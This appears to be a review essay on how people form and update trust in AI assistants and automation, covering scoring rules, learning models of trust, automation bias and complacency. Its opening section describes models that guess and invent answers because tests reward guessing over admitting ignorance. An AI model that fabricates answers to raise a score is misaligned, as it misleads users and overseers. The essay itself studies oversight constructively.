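Hedging too often on correct answers can make an AI's stated confidence less useful to people. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answers were correct, and revealed the truth after each bet. People who saw five confident wrong answers lowered their later bets more than people who saw five hesitant right ones, but both groups then earned less per bet (about 4.0 and 4.2 cents) than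 people who had seen neither (5.2 cents).

### Scoring rules for "I don't know"

Dislike of refusals can affect the models, because developers train them partly on people's preferences. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare two models' replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies.

Standard tests also give little credit for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

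Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The guessing model scores higher on accuracy, 70% to 60%, although it would give a lawyer 30 false answers and the cautious model would give her none.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If c is the chance that the model's answer is right, then

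expected score from answering = c − (1 − c) × penalty

Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero, which happens when c is greater than penalty / (1 + penalty). For answering to be worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty has to be t / (1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Cautious model's score | Guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
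| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −200 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. The AA-Omniscience score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards a model for answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is far too low a threshold for a question about a filing deadline.

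Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the user and the task. An overseer with one task, however, can estimate it. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, a right label raised people's accuracy by 7 points compared with no label, and a wrong one lowered it by 27. The penalty is therefore 27/7, or about 3.9, and suggesting a label helps on average only if it is at least 79% likely to be right. The 7-point gain could be due to chance, so the true threshold could well be higher.

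Under this rule, "I don't know" always earns zero, so anyone counting refusals can score them without finding out what the model would have said. A model that declines too much still loses the points it would have earned by answering. One that declines everything scores zero, whereas it could score 100% on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions.

The threshold protects users only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for this by running the same test at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. The rule can't be used for safety refusals, because it gives a full point for any correct answer, including one that tells a stalker where someone lives.

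## How a run of successes and failures becomes an estimate

The lawyer learns how her 200 contracts turned out one at a time, over months, and each outcome changes her opinion of the assistant a little or a lot. Psychologists describe this process with learning models, formulas that turn a series of outcomes into a running estimate. The models come from non-AI research on how people learn probabilities from experience, but researchers have since fitted them to people's judgments of automated advice and simulated AI. The models differ mainly in how much weight they give the newest outcome. For now, we assume the lawyer finds out whether each answer was right, though in practice many errors go unseen.

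### Counting, correcting and recalling

She could count every case equally and take the share that were right. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. It treats her starting opinion as a number of imaginary past cases:

estimate = (imagined successes + real successes) / (imagined cases + real cases)

If a user begins as though she had already seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, her estimate of the AI's reliability is 0.80. If the first real answer is wrong, her estimate drops to 8/11, or about 0.73. But after 100 real answers, 80 of them right, another wrong answer lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.79.

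This is the right method if the assistant's reliability never changes. But suppose it gets 160 of its first 200 answers right, and then an update cuts its reliability to 50%. After 50 more answers, she would still estimate its reliability at about 74%, because the old cases count as much as the new ones.

The delta rule doesn't need a count. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards the newest outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

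new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

With an estimate of 0.80 and a learning rate of 0.1, a success raises the estimate to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.72. Older cases count for less. The latest one makes up 10% of the estimate, the one before it 9%, and the last seven together just over half. After the bad update, 50 answers would bring this estimate down to about 0.50. The drawback is that the estimate keeps moving up and down even if the assistant stays the same.

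In that example, a failure moved the estimate four times as far as a success did. The lawyer expected the assistant to be right, so she learned little from a success. She was not judging failures more harshly. At 80% reliability she will see four successes for every failure, so the small rises and large drops cancel out.

The two-speed delta rule keeps two estimates, one slow to learn and one fast. The person normally uses the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, since a wide gap suggests that the assistant has changed. Suppose both start at 0.80, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3, and the lawyer switches when they differ by more than 0.25. A wrong answer lowers the slow estimate to 0.76 and the fast one to 0.56, so she stays with 0.76. A second wrong answer lowers them to 0.72 and 0.39, and she switches to 0.39. If the next answer is right, they rise to 0.74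 and 0.57, and she returns to the slow estimate, so one success largely restores the trust she lost after two errors.

In memory-sampling models, the lawyer judges the assistant's reliability by recalling some past cases when someone asks, rather than by keeping a running estimate. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues built a model of this kind for people using an automated search aid. The strength of a memory falls with the square root of its age, so a case from 100 trials ago is a fifth as strong as one from 4 trials ago, and cases that resemble the present one count for more. If the lawyer recalls many cases, her answer will be close to the delta rule's. If she recalls only one, she may call the assistant excellent on Monday and useless on Tuesday, even if she has seen no new cases in between.

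### Which account fits people's judgments

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) and a companion paper, students classified ships on a simulated maritime display with advice from conventional automation, not an AI assistant. Each student chose one of six ship types, saw the automation's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. After every ship, the students estimated how likely the automation was to be right about the next one. Its reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it was right about 95% of the time for 40 ships, then 55% for the next 40, then 95% again. The students' estimates followed the true reliability but lagged behind it and didn't fully catch up.

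Researchers later fitted seven learning models, and an eighth in which people learned nothing, to the judgments of 240 of these students in eight conditions. The two-speed delta rule fitted best overall in seven of the eight conditions. A single learning rate couldn't reproduce both the large swings after each outcome and the slower drift over dozens of ships.

Those swings were large because the latest outcome strongly affected students' estimates, which were higher just after a correct recommendation than just after a wrong one. This was unjustified, because each block of ships contained a fixed number of correct recommendations, so each correct one made the next slightly less likely to be correct. Giving weight to the latest outcome makes more sense outside a laboratory, where an assistant that has just failed may have received a bad update, or the lawyer may have moved on to a kind of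 contract that the assistant handles poorly.

The best-fitting model also varied from student to student. For 83% of students, there was a clear winner. Among them, the model that counts all cases equally fitted best for at most 9% in any condition, the two delta rules together for 26% to 61%, and the model without any learning for 7% to 47%. The no-learning model did especially well in a condition where students started out knowing that the automation had a 90% record, which then fell to 70% for 40 ships before recovering. That meant 12 wrong recommendations instead of 4, and many students' estimates showed no sign of the change. Some of these students may not have been trying, although the researchers had already excluded 20 others who seemed not to be. But an overseer who has read that an assistant is 90% accurate could also see a modest decline and not revise her opinion.

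### First impressions

If people followed a delta rule exactly, the effect of early experiences would soon fade. At a learning rate of 0.1, only about an eighth of a failure's effect is left after 20 successes. An experiment in *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, suggests that the effect of a bad start can last longer.

Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For one group, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong and the next 20 were right. For another, all of the first 20 were right. In the first group, trust fell sharply after the early error and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. When the aid failed for the second group, their trust also fell sharply, to slightly below where it had started. The first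 group lost less trust when the aid failed a second time.

After a bad start, people can even lose trust in a system while it improves. In another experiment with automation, people's trust fell as a system improved from 50% to 100% reliability, but rose when the improving system started at 70%. A lawyer who loses trust in an assistant after a bad first week may therefore keep a low opinion of much better versions, particularly if she stops using it and sees no new cases.

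How recently errors occurred also matters. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez (2006) used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system and found that the more recent the system's errors were, the less reliable people judged it to be and the less they trusted it. Two overseers who have seen the same number of successes and failures can therefore reach different estimates if one saw the failures more recently.

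### When successes and failures have different learning rates

The delta rule so far has used one learning rate for every outcome. If people learn more from one kind of outcome than from the other, their estimates end up in the wrong place. Let p be the true reliability, s the learning rate after a success and f the learning rate after a failure. The estimate stops drifting when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards:

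p × s × (1 − estimate) = (1 − p) × f × estimate

which gives

estimate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, rates of 0.1 for success and 0.05 for failure give an estimate of about 0.89. Rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give about 0.67. Only the ratio of the two rates affects where the estimate settles:

| True reliability | If a success counts double | If they count equally | If a failure counts double |
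|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Seeing more cases doesn't correct these estimates. The lawyer could see every outcome for ten years and her estimate could still stay around 89% or 67%, depending on whether successes or failures change it more.

Much of the research on automation points to the last column rather than the second, where her estimate is too high because confirmed successes always count for too much.

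### Distrust after visible errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve it. Similarly, an overseer who can explain an AI's error, for example by saying "it always struggles with scanned pages", may forgive the error too easily.

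Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how single outcomes affected people's trust in an automated aid. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

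| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. This difference held even though some participants saw as many as 12 failures in 40 trials.

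The delta rule predicts part of that imbalance even for someone who treats successes and failures alike. By the end, trust averaged about 71 across the three levels of reliability. At an estimate of 0.71, a failure should move the estimate about 2.4 times as far as a success (0.71 / 0.29). When only the correctness of the recommendation differed, the observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. The extra penalty for failure was therefore modest, although the comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't an estimate of probability. The delta rule also predicts larger drops for people using the better aids, because they trusted those aids more. The experiment didn't find larger drops, but it was probably too small to detect a difference of that size.

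The table also shows that people judged the aid partly by things it didn't control. A wrong recommendation reduced trust less if the participant ignored it and chose correctly. The lawyer would probably hold a wrong deadline against the assistant less if she caught it before filing, though the assistant's error would be the same. A right recommendation increased trust more when the participant had first chosen wrongly, so an answer the lawyer couldn't have found herself would impress her more than one she already knew.

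The reverse may apply to errors. People lost slightly more trust when the aid was wrong about a picture they had recognised themselves (5.0 points against 4.2), but this could be chance. In more direct tests, with an aid that helped people detect targets, errors on easy targets damaged trust most. It is reasonable to judge a colleague this way, since a junior lawyer who can't find the date on a contract probably can't interpret its indemnity clause either. The inference is weaker for an AI assistant, which can fail at something a person finds trivial and still do well at something difficult.

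Research on "algorithm aversion" also supports this. The term refers to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs better than the alternative. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of how people use AI advice, cites research in which evidence of an AI's good past performance did little to reduce resistance to its advice.

High expectations may be one reason. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* found that people expect fewer errors than such algorithms make and are willing to accept even fewer. In hiring, people expected an algorithm to overlook about five fewer suitable applicants per hundred than a human expert would. Under the delta rule, a failure lowers a high estimate more than a low one. At a learning rate of 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 95% accuracy by 9.5 points and an estimate of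 60% by 6. The person who started at 95% still has the higher estimate, but she may stop using the assistant anyway if she demands near-perfection.

### What decides which outcome dominates

An overseer's estimate depends on how far each success or failure moves it and on how many of each she sees. In the experiments on distrust, people learned of every failure within seconds. But suppose the lawyer learns of only 15% of the errors made by an assistant that is 80% accurate, and counts the other errors as right answers. Of 100 answers, 20 are wrong, but she records 97 successes and 3 failures. Even if she gives each failure twice the weight of a success, her estimate is about 94%. She would have to give each failure about eight times the weight of a success to reach the true 80%.

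Choosing when to use an assistant can have a similar effect. Blaha and colleagues tested their memory model against 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, a participant could call on an automated aid that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for one that was always right. When the automated aid failed, its arrow vanished from the screen, so its failures were hard to miss. Yet the participants' average estimate of its reliability was above 70%, as was the model's. This is probably because participants could see information, such as the age of the aid's data, that showed when it would fail. They mostly called on it when it was going to work, so the success rate they saw was higher than its overall reliability.

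An assistant's stated confidence can also determine which outcomes people learn from. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence from 0% to 100%. The participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned the truth. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence was either fairly accurate, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant it was probably wrong).

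| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for exaggerated or understated confidence within 50 trials. Li and Steyvers explain this with a version of the delta rule that learns two things, how much to trust the AI in general and how much to read into its confidence:

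log odds that the AI is right = general trust + sensitivity × log odds of its stated confidence

Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With the overconfident AI, general trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. By these averages, people at first thought an answer the AI gave with 60% confidence had about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, they put that chance at about 32%.

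The learning rates for general trust differed between right and wrong answers, and which was higher depended on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. When it was overconfident, people learned faster from its wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than from its right ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, they learned faster from its right answers (0.51) than from its wrong ones (0.14). Li and Steyvers interpret this as people learning most from the most informative errors. A wrong answer given with high confidence shows that the AI is overconfident, and a right answer given with low confidence shows that it is underconfident. So neither successes nor failures always affect trust more. An assistant that hedges too much could gain trust quickly from its successes, while one that sounds sure of everything should lose trust quickly when it is wrong, if the user finds out.

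Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of people were still right on no more than 60% of the later trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who failed to learn had seen the same kind of evidence as those who learned, but they stayed close to their original assumption. In the fitted model, they barely changed how they used the confidence scores when the AI was wrong, with a rate of 0.015 compared with 0.50 for those who learned.

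These participants had unusually good conditions for learning, with immediate feedback on every answer and nothing else to do. The lawyer may wait months for an outcome, and by then she is unlikely to remember how confident the assistant sounded.

### Rare failures in small samples

A serious failure may be so rare that most overseers haven't seen one. Suppose an AI assistant invents a court case in 1% of its research answers, and a lawyer has checked 50 answers carefully enough to catch any invented case. The chance that she has seen none is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

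| Invented cases among 50 answers | Chance | Failure rate she would infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| One | 31% | 2% |
| Two or more | 9% | 4% or higher |

If 100 lawyers each did this, about 60 would conclude that the assistant never invents cases. The other 40 would think it invents them at least twice as often as it does. The average of all 100 estimates would be about right, but most of the lawyers would underestimate the risk without making any error of memory or reasoning. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, a lawyer would need to see about 300 answers in a row without an invented case.

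Long experience doesn't solve the problem if the estimate depends mostly on recent cases. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last 22 cases make up 90% of the estimate, and a failure that occurs in 1% of cases has an 80% chance of not appearing among them. A lawyer who learned this way would estimate the assistant's reliability at above 99% about four-fifths of the time, even after thousands of answers. After a failure, her estimate would drop to about 90% and then climb back over the next 22 answers. She would be slightly too confident most of the time and far too distrustful for short periods. If she told a colleague about the assistant, she would probably do so while she was too confident.

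In psychology studies of gambles and other risky choices that didn't involve AI, people who learn about a rare event from their own experience tend to give it less weight than people who read its probability, a difference known as the description–experience gap. A warning that an AI assistant invents one case in every hundred could therefore worry a new user more than it worries someone who has used the assistant for months.

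### Carrying an opinion from one task to another

A lawyer may use the same chat assistant to format a letter, summarise a judgment and calculate a deadline. Its reliability can differ greatly between these tasks, so the lawyer should keep a separate estimate for each. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people do this.

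The researchers had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order. They set its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. They picked these values for convenience rather than measuring a current model. Each task had ten trials. Participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

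People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a person's final estimate on one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 90% accurate, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is 30% accurate. When both move on to travel planning, the first will expect it to be roughly 18 to 26 points more accurate than the second will, though neither has seen it plan a trip.

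People carried their own estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for that estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no detectable difference. A mistaken opinion of the assistant formed on one task can therefore affect how people judge it on another. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

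After watching the assistant write fluent letters, the lawyer may expect its legal research to be equally good. Some of this confidence is reasonable, since a company that builds a good summariser may also build a good research tool. But if she doesn't see how the research turns out, she has no evidence to correct her expectation.

Personal disposition also affects the starting estimate. Before seeing any results on a task, people who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of trust in automation estimated the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

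Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues calculated the correct change using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. To account for how firmly each person held the initial estimate, they asked what that person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. If an error should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 73%, people on average lowered it only to about 76%.

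This half-sized step seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which people are said to overreact to errors, and with the strong effect of the latest outcome on the students classifying ships. The amount of experience may explain part of the difference, since the AI participants saw ten cases per task and the students classified 120 or 160 ships. If someone's starting opinion is worth ten imagined cases, Bayes' rule gives the first real case a weight of 1/11, or 0.09, the tenth a weight of 0.05 and the hundredth less than 0.01. A person with a constant learning rate of 0.05 would react too little to the first nine cases and too much from the eleventh onwards. The tasks also differed in other ways. The half-sized step is an average over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether errors moved people more than successes did.

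### Does anyone remember an AI's successes better than its failures?

There seems to be no experiment showing that people remember more of an AI's right answers than its wrong ones. A suitable experiment would give people equal numbers of each, make sure they knew at the time which were which, and test days or weeks later how many of each they remembered. Experiments that track trust or estimated reliability from trial to trial don't test this, because people give each rating moments after seeing the outcome and have little time to forget it.

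*The AI Memory Gap* comes closest to testing whether people remember when an AI was right, but it tested memory for who had produced an idea. When people had worked without AI, they correctly recognised 97.6% of the items a week later, compared with 87.9% when the AI had supplied both the idea and the wording. People may therefore remember an AI's contributions less well in general. But if they forgot its successes and failures equally often, their estimate of its reliability would stay the same on average.

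*Judgment of Covariation* (Mata, 2016) reviews older research that gives reasons to expect memory to favour either successes or failures. People are better at remembering cases that fit their expectations, so someone who already thinks well of the assistant would remember more of its successes. But people also remember cases that stand out, so they might remember a court case the assistant invented better than its fortieth accurate summary.

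An overseer's estimate alone isn't enough to tell whether she has forgotten some failures or learned too little from them. If the lawyer remembers all 80 successes among 100 answers but only 10 of the 20 failures, she will put the assistant's reliability at 80/90, or 89%. Her estimate would also settle at 89% if she remembered everything but learned half as much from a failure as from a success. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask her to list the failures and compare her list with a record of what happened.

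## From a high estimate to unchecked reliance

A high estimate of an assistant's reliability can do harm only by changing what the overseer does. If the lawyer believes that her contract assistant never misses a fault, her client is still safe as long as she reads every contract, but she may start to read fewer. Most of the evidence on whether people check less when they trust a system comes from conventional automation, such as cockpit aids and alarms, and only a little comes from language models.

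### Overtrust, complacency and automation bias

Overtrust is an attitude. The lawyer overtrusts the contract assistant if she believes it catches every faulty contract when it catches 60% of them.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The lawyer is complacent if she files the unflagged contracts unread even though she knows that the assistant misses 40% of the faults.

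Automation bias is an error in the decision itself, in which a person follows wrong advice, or fails to act because no warning came, instead of using other available evidence. Suppose the lawyer looks up a filing deadline, reads "30 days" in the statute, and still enters the assistant's 60 days in her diary. She isn't complacent, because she checked the answer, but she trusted the assistant over better evidence.

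Some researchers use "automation bias" more broadly, to include following advice without checking it, so it often overlaps with complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that attention plays a central part in both. The review also found that both occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't cure complacency.

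### How checking could dwindle

Researchers worry about a feedback loop. When an overseer notices no failures, her estimate of the assistant's reliability rises and she checks its work less. She is then less likely to notice failures, so her estimate rises again.

Suppose a chat assistant is right 80% of the time, and a lawyer who uses it catches half of the errors in the answers she checks. At first she expects 10% of its answers to be wrong, and she checks five answers for every one she expects to be wrong. Each month she assumes she caught every error the assistant made.

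| Month | Error rate she expects | Share of answers she checks | Errors caught per 100 answers | Errors missed per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 1.25% | about 6% | about 0.6 | about 19.4 |

The assistant is equally bad throughout. If p is its true accuracy, d the chance that a check catches an error, and m the number of answers she checks for each one she expects to be wrong, then

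next month's expected error rate = m × (1 − p) × d × this month's expected error rate

Here the multiplier is 5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5, so her expected error rate halves every month. If the multiplier is above 1, the rate rises instead. With an assistant that is right only half the time, the multiplier would be 1.25, and she would check more each month until she was checking everything. The slide towards no checking is therefore a hazard of fairly good assistants. To avoid it with her current assistant, she would have to check more than ten answers for every error she expected.

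This is only arithmetic. Whether people behave this way is a question for experiments.

### Which links the experiments measured

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) proposed a loop of this kind and an opposing one, in which a failure lowers trust and increases checking. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger. They tested this with the simulated life-support system described earlier, in which a conventional automated aid diagnosed faults for engineering students. Students could confirm each diagnosis by opening particular readings, and the software logged every reading they opened.

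In the first experiment, 42 students worked with some version of the aid and 14 worked without it. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students failed to identify the same fault.

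The second experiment, with 88 students, appears to be the source of the trust ratings described earlier. Every student received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones, and half had also received one at the start. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

| Link in the loop | What Manzey and colleagues found |
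|---|---|
| Seeing no failures raises trust | Measured: trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated |
| Higher trust reduces checking | Mostly not found: students opened fewer optional readings, but kept opening over 90% of the necessary ones |
| Less checking lets errors through | Partly: incomplete checks accounted for 13 of the 29 wrong acceptances in the two experiments |
| Errors that get through raise trust further | Not tested |

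The evidence for the second link is weaker. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which is arguably just efficient. The share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 93.5%. In the second experiment, that share didn't reliably fall either, even over 20 correct diagnoses. A longer run of successes didn't make students more likely to accept the final error. Among those who had never seen a failure, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that confidence made students less vigilant.

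An early failure made students check more. Those who had seen one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered. So a trust rating may be a poor guide to how closely someone is checking.

Some students also opened readings without taking them in. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, five had opened every necessary reading, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues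 call this "looking but not seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The lawyer's checks could therefore get worse without becoming less frequent. In the arithmetic above, d would fall while the share of answers she checks stayed the same, and her estimate of the assistant would still rise.

The last link, from missed errors back to higher trust, could hardly have appeared in these experiments. A student who ordered the wrong repair would normally see a warning light stay red, so skipping a check didn't hide the failure for long. The lawyer gets no such signal when she files a faulty contract. The loop is most plausible in work like hers, where errors surface late or never, but the last link remains an inference. The experiments also lasted hours, while habits at work form over months.

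### Wrong prompts in a flight simulator

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, from 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simplified flying task, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to an event. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

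The aid failed to prompt students on 6 of 100 events, and on another 6 occasions it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted. According to Aviation Today, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Aided students also followed 65% of the wrong prompts. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group.

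Professional pilots were also vulnerable. In a related simulation, the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a real fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, even though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka repeated the student task with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. A reminder to verify, shown with each prompt, also made no difference. A second signature on the assistant's work may therefore protect a law firm less than its partners assume.

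### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested whether doctors are similarly vulnerable to language models. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). According to NEJM Clinician, one group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

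The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than the control group. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the control group, and their top-choice diagnoses were correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points. (The newsletter gives the first gap as 14 points, although the two averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.) Only three of the six cases contained errors. If those three accounted for the whole 11.6-point gap, the difference on them would have been about 23 points.

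These professionals had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice, so they are a closer match for the lawyer than students in a simulator are. But the control group also received advice from ChatGPT, and theirs was better, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice and doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. The planted errors were also far more frequent than a user would tolerate for long. The published summaries don't report how reliable the physicians thought ChatGPT was, so they may have overrated it or simply found its reasoning persuasive in those cases.

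How much a person relies on an assistant also depends on how good she thinks her own judgment is. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested how AI support affects that confidence. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help remembering and judging information. Those who worked without help judged their own performance most accurately. Those who handed over only the judgment became overconfident, and those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident.

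Either mistake could reduce checking. An overconfident lawyer thinks her work with the assistant is already good enough. An underconfident one may notice that an answer looks odd, assume she is the one who is mistaken, and accept it, even if her estimate of the assistant is accurate. The study measured confidence, not checking, so these effects are inferences.

### Why false alarms and misses affect behaviour differently

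In theory, compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance in the narrow sense (not acting when there is no warning) should be separate. An overseer's compliance should depend on how often warnings are right, and her reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no warning. False alarms would then lead the lawyer to disregard flags, which is the "cry wolf" effect, and misses would lead her to read unflagged contracts.

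Experiments with conventional automation support only half of this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a marker with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some students had no aid. Others had an alarm for gauge failures that either was perfect, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

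| | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Share of the alarm's errors that students accepted | none to accept | 35% | 5% |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students who knew that every alarm was real responded to it at once. False alarms, however, reduced both compliance and reliance. Students who got false alarms had no reason to check the gauge when the alarm was silent, since their alarm never missed a failure. But they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge anyway. They were also slower to respond to failures than students with no aid.

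One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the system is generally poor. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red or green signal appeared before every image, and students learned the truth after each one, so both kinds of error were equally visible. False alarms still had the wider effect. Raising the accuracy of green signals from 75% to 95% had no clear effect on how far students followed red ones. But when only 75% of red signals were right, students didn't rely on green signals at all, although 90% of those were right.

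The students may have been more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. If so, anything that lowered their trust in the system would first make them doubt it when it didn't signal a target.

Wickens and Colcombe found contrary evidence in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, which tested student pilots with an alert for approaching aircraft. The basic version of one form of the alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts among 80 aircraft, while a more sensitive version gave 16 false alarms and missed 4. With more false alarms, pilots complied less but did better at the flying task, as the theory of separate effects predicts.

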